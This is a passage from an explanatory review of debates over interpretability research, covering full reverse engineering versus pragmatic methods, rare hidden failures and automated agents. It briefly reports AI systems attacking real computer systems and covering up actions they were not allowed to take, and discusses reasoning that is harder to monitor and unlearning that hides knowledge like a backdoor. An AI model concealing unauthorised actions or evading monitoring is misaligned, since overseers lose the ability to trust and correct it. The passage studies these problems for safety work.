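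They also argue that any short explanation of a modern model must leave something out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. They expect short explanations to omit the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and failures are most likely.

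This is a good argument against a short explanation of the whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. A very long complete account could also be useful if people could search it. No programmer remembers all the code in an operating system, but they can look up the part that has gone wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, for example, researchers spent months identifying parts involved in one task, but those parts did the task less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this kind of verdict with examples of findings that improved later models. In 2013, two researchers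 used a new attribution method to design a leading image classifier, and the discovery of a type of attention head that continues repeated patterns led to better designs for an alternative to transformers.

They instead recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers find a direction associated with honesty and strengthen or weaken it without first working out which neurons produce it. The steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was a tool of this kind. The pragmatists and the sceptics therefore agree on much of what researchers should do next, though the sceptics put less value on studying circuits. Researchers who work at this higher level still need the same controls.

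### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities over the previous year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

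One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning does become less reliable, developers would have to look for warning signs in the activations instead.

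AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which details of the situation influenced it. Finally, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character sometimes change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers hope studying the inside of a model will help them predict when this will happen.

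These reasons are about urgency, so they would apply even if Cammarata were right that full reverse engineering is possible. A method that takes ten years is too slow to explain an incident from last month.

### Do readable parts make a predictable whole?

Cammarata expects to explain a network's behaviour by building up from a list of well-understood parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of the behaviour comes from how the parts are organised, and they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers.

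The results from small networks support Cammarata's view. The account of modular addition predicts the output for every pair of numbers, and the account of the bracket-counting circuit predicted mistakes that the researchers had not yet seen. Both networks are tiny, and their designers chose tasks with a clear right answer.

Small errors in describing a large model can add up. If a computation has 100 steps and our account of each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole account is right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This may be too pessimistic, because later layers can correct or ignore an error. Still, the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku became less reliable over longer paths, and Google DeepMind lists self-repair among its reasons for thinking that full reverse engineering is far off. Language models also write long answers, use tools and respond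 to the results, so a complete account of how a model produces one token covers only a small part of what it does.

A fair test would use descriptions of a network's parts to predict its answers to unfamiliar prompts, then compare those predictions with the baseline testingthewaters proposed, which is what someone could guess from the prompts alone. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether neuron descriptions predict when a neuron will be active, which is easier than predicting what the model will do.

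### Can failures hide in what nobody has explained?

Averages are poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and an explanation that leaves out its weak activations raises the loss by 2.9%, or 0.058. If the explanation misses a behaviour that affects one token in 100,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the correct token becomes about 150 times less probable, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005. The 0.058 increase could include more than 1,000 such failures.

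Bushnaq similarly argued that a sparse autoencoder that captured only a tenth of a model's features might raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit, since many features matter on few texts. When Haiku refused the request in scrambled spelling, most of the relevant activity was in the unexplained part of the graph.

A partial look inside a network can reveal a problem that does not show up in test scores. For example, unlearning tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and a model that has gone through it may fail questions about computer attacks and appear safe. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of publicly released unlearned models and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The mechanism resembled a backdoor, in which certain inputs switch a behaviour on or off.

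The Sonnet 4.5 audit also supports the pragmatic view, because a single vector exposed behaviour that the standard tests had missed. In both cases, however, researchers already suspected something and knew roughly where to look. Neither result measures how many unsuspected problems remain. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

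Explaining every neuron would reduce this risk, but even a model as simple as the three-number apartment formula can fail when parts that are each well understood combine in an unusual way.

### Can AI agents do the analysis?

At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 140 years of full-time work to study the 1.7 million neurons in K2-Horizon's 32B model. Cammarata's plan therefore depends on AI agents to design and run many experiments. Agents have already written descriptions that predict when neurons will be active, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent help choose the neurons for their safety tests. Google DeepMind also counts investigations that agents can carry out as progress, so support for automation extends beyond those who hope for full reverse engineering.

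More tests also produce more false discoveries. If an agent checks 1.7 million neurons for a link with deception and uses the usual 5% threshold, it will report about 85,000 links even if none exist. A stricter threshold solves this, but results also depend on choices made during the analysis. Méloux and colleagues cite a neuroscience study in which different research groups reached different results from the same data and question. With agents, a developer can repeat an analysis many times and see how often the conclusion changes. However, copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams.

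*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes an approach between the pragmatic and ambitious ones. Researchers train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, instead of having agents form and test hypotheses. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. The explanation is therefore trained to predict behaviour, whereas a natural language autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct an activation. But the assistant is trained on a particular set of questions and texts, so like any surrogate it could fail on others.

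tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. That would let developers examine a new model with an older one they trust more. The similarity might not extend to concepts that only the stronger model has learned, which the older model would be least able to describe. Developers could measure how well a weaker model copes with stronger ones by planting hidden behaviours in increasingly capable models and counting how many it finds in each.
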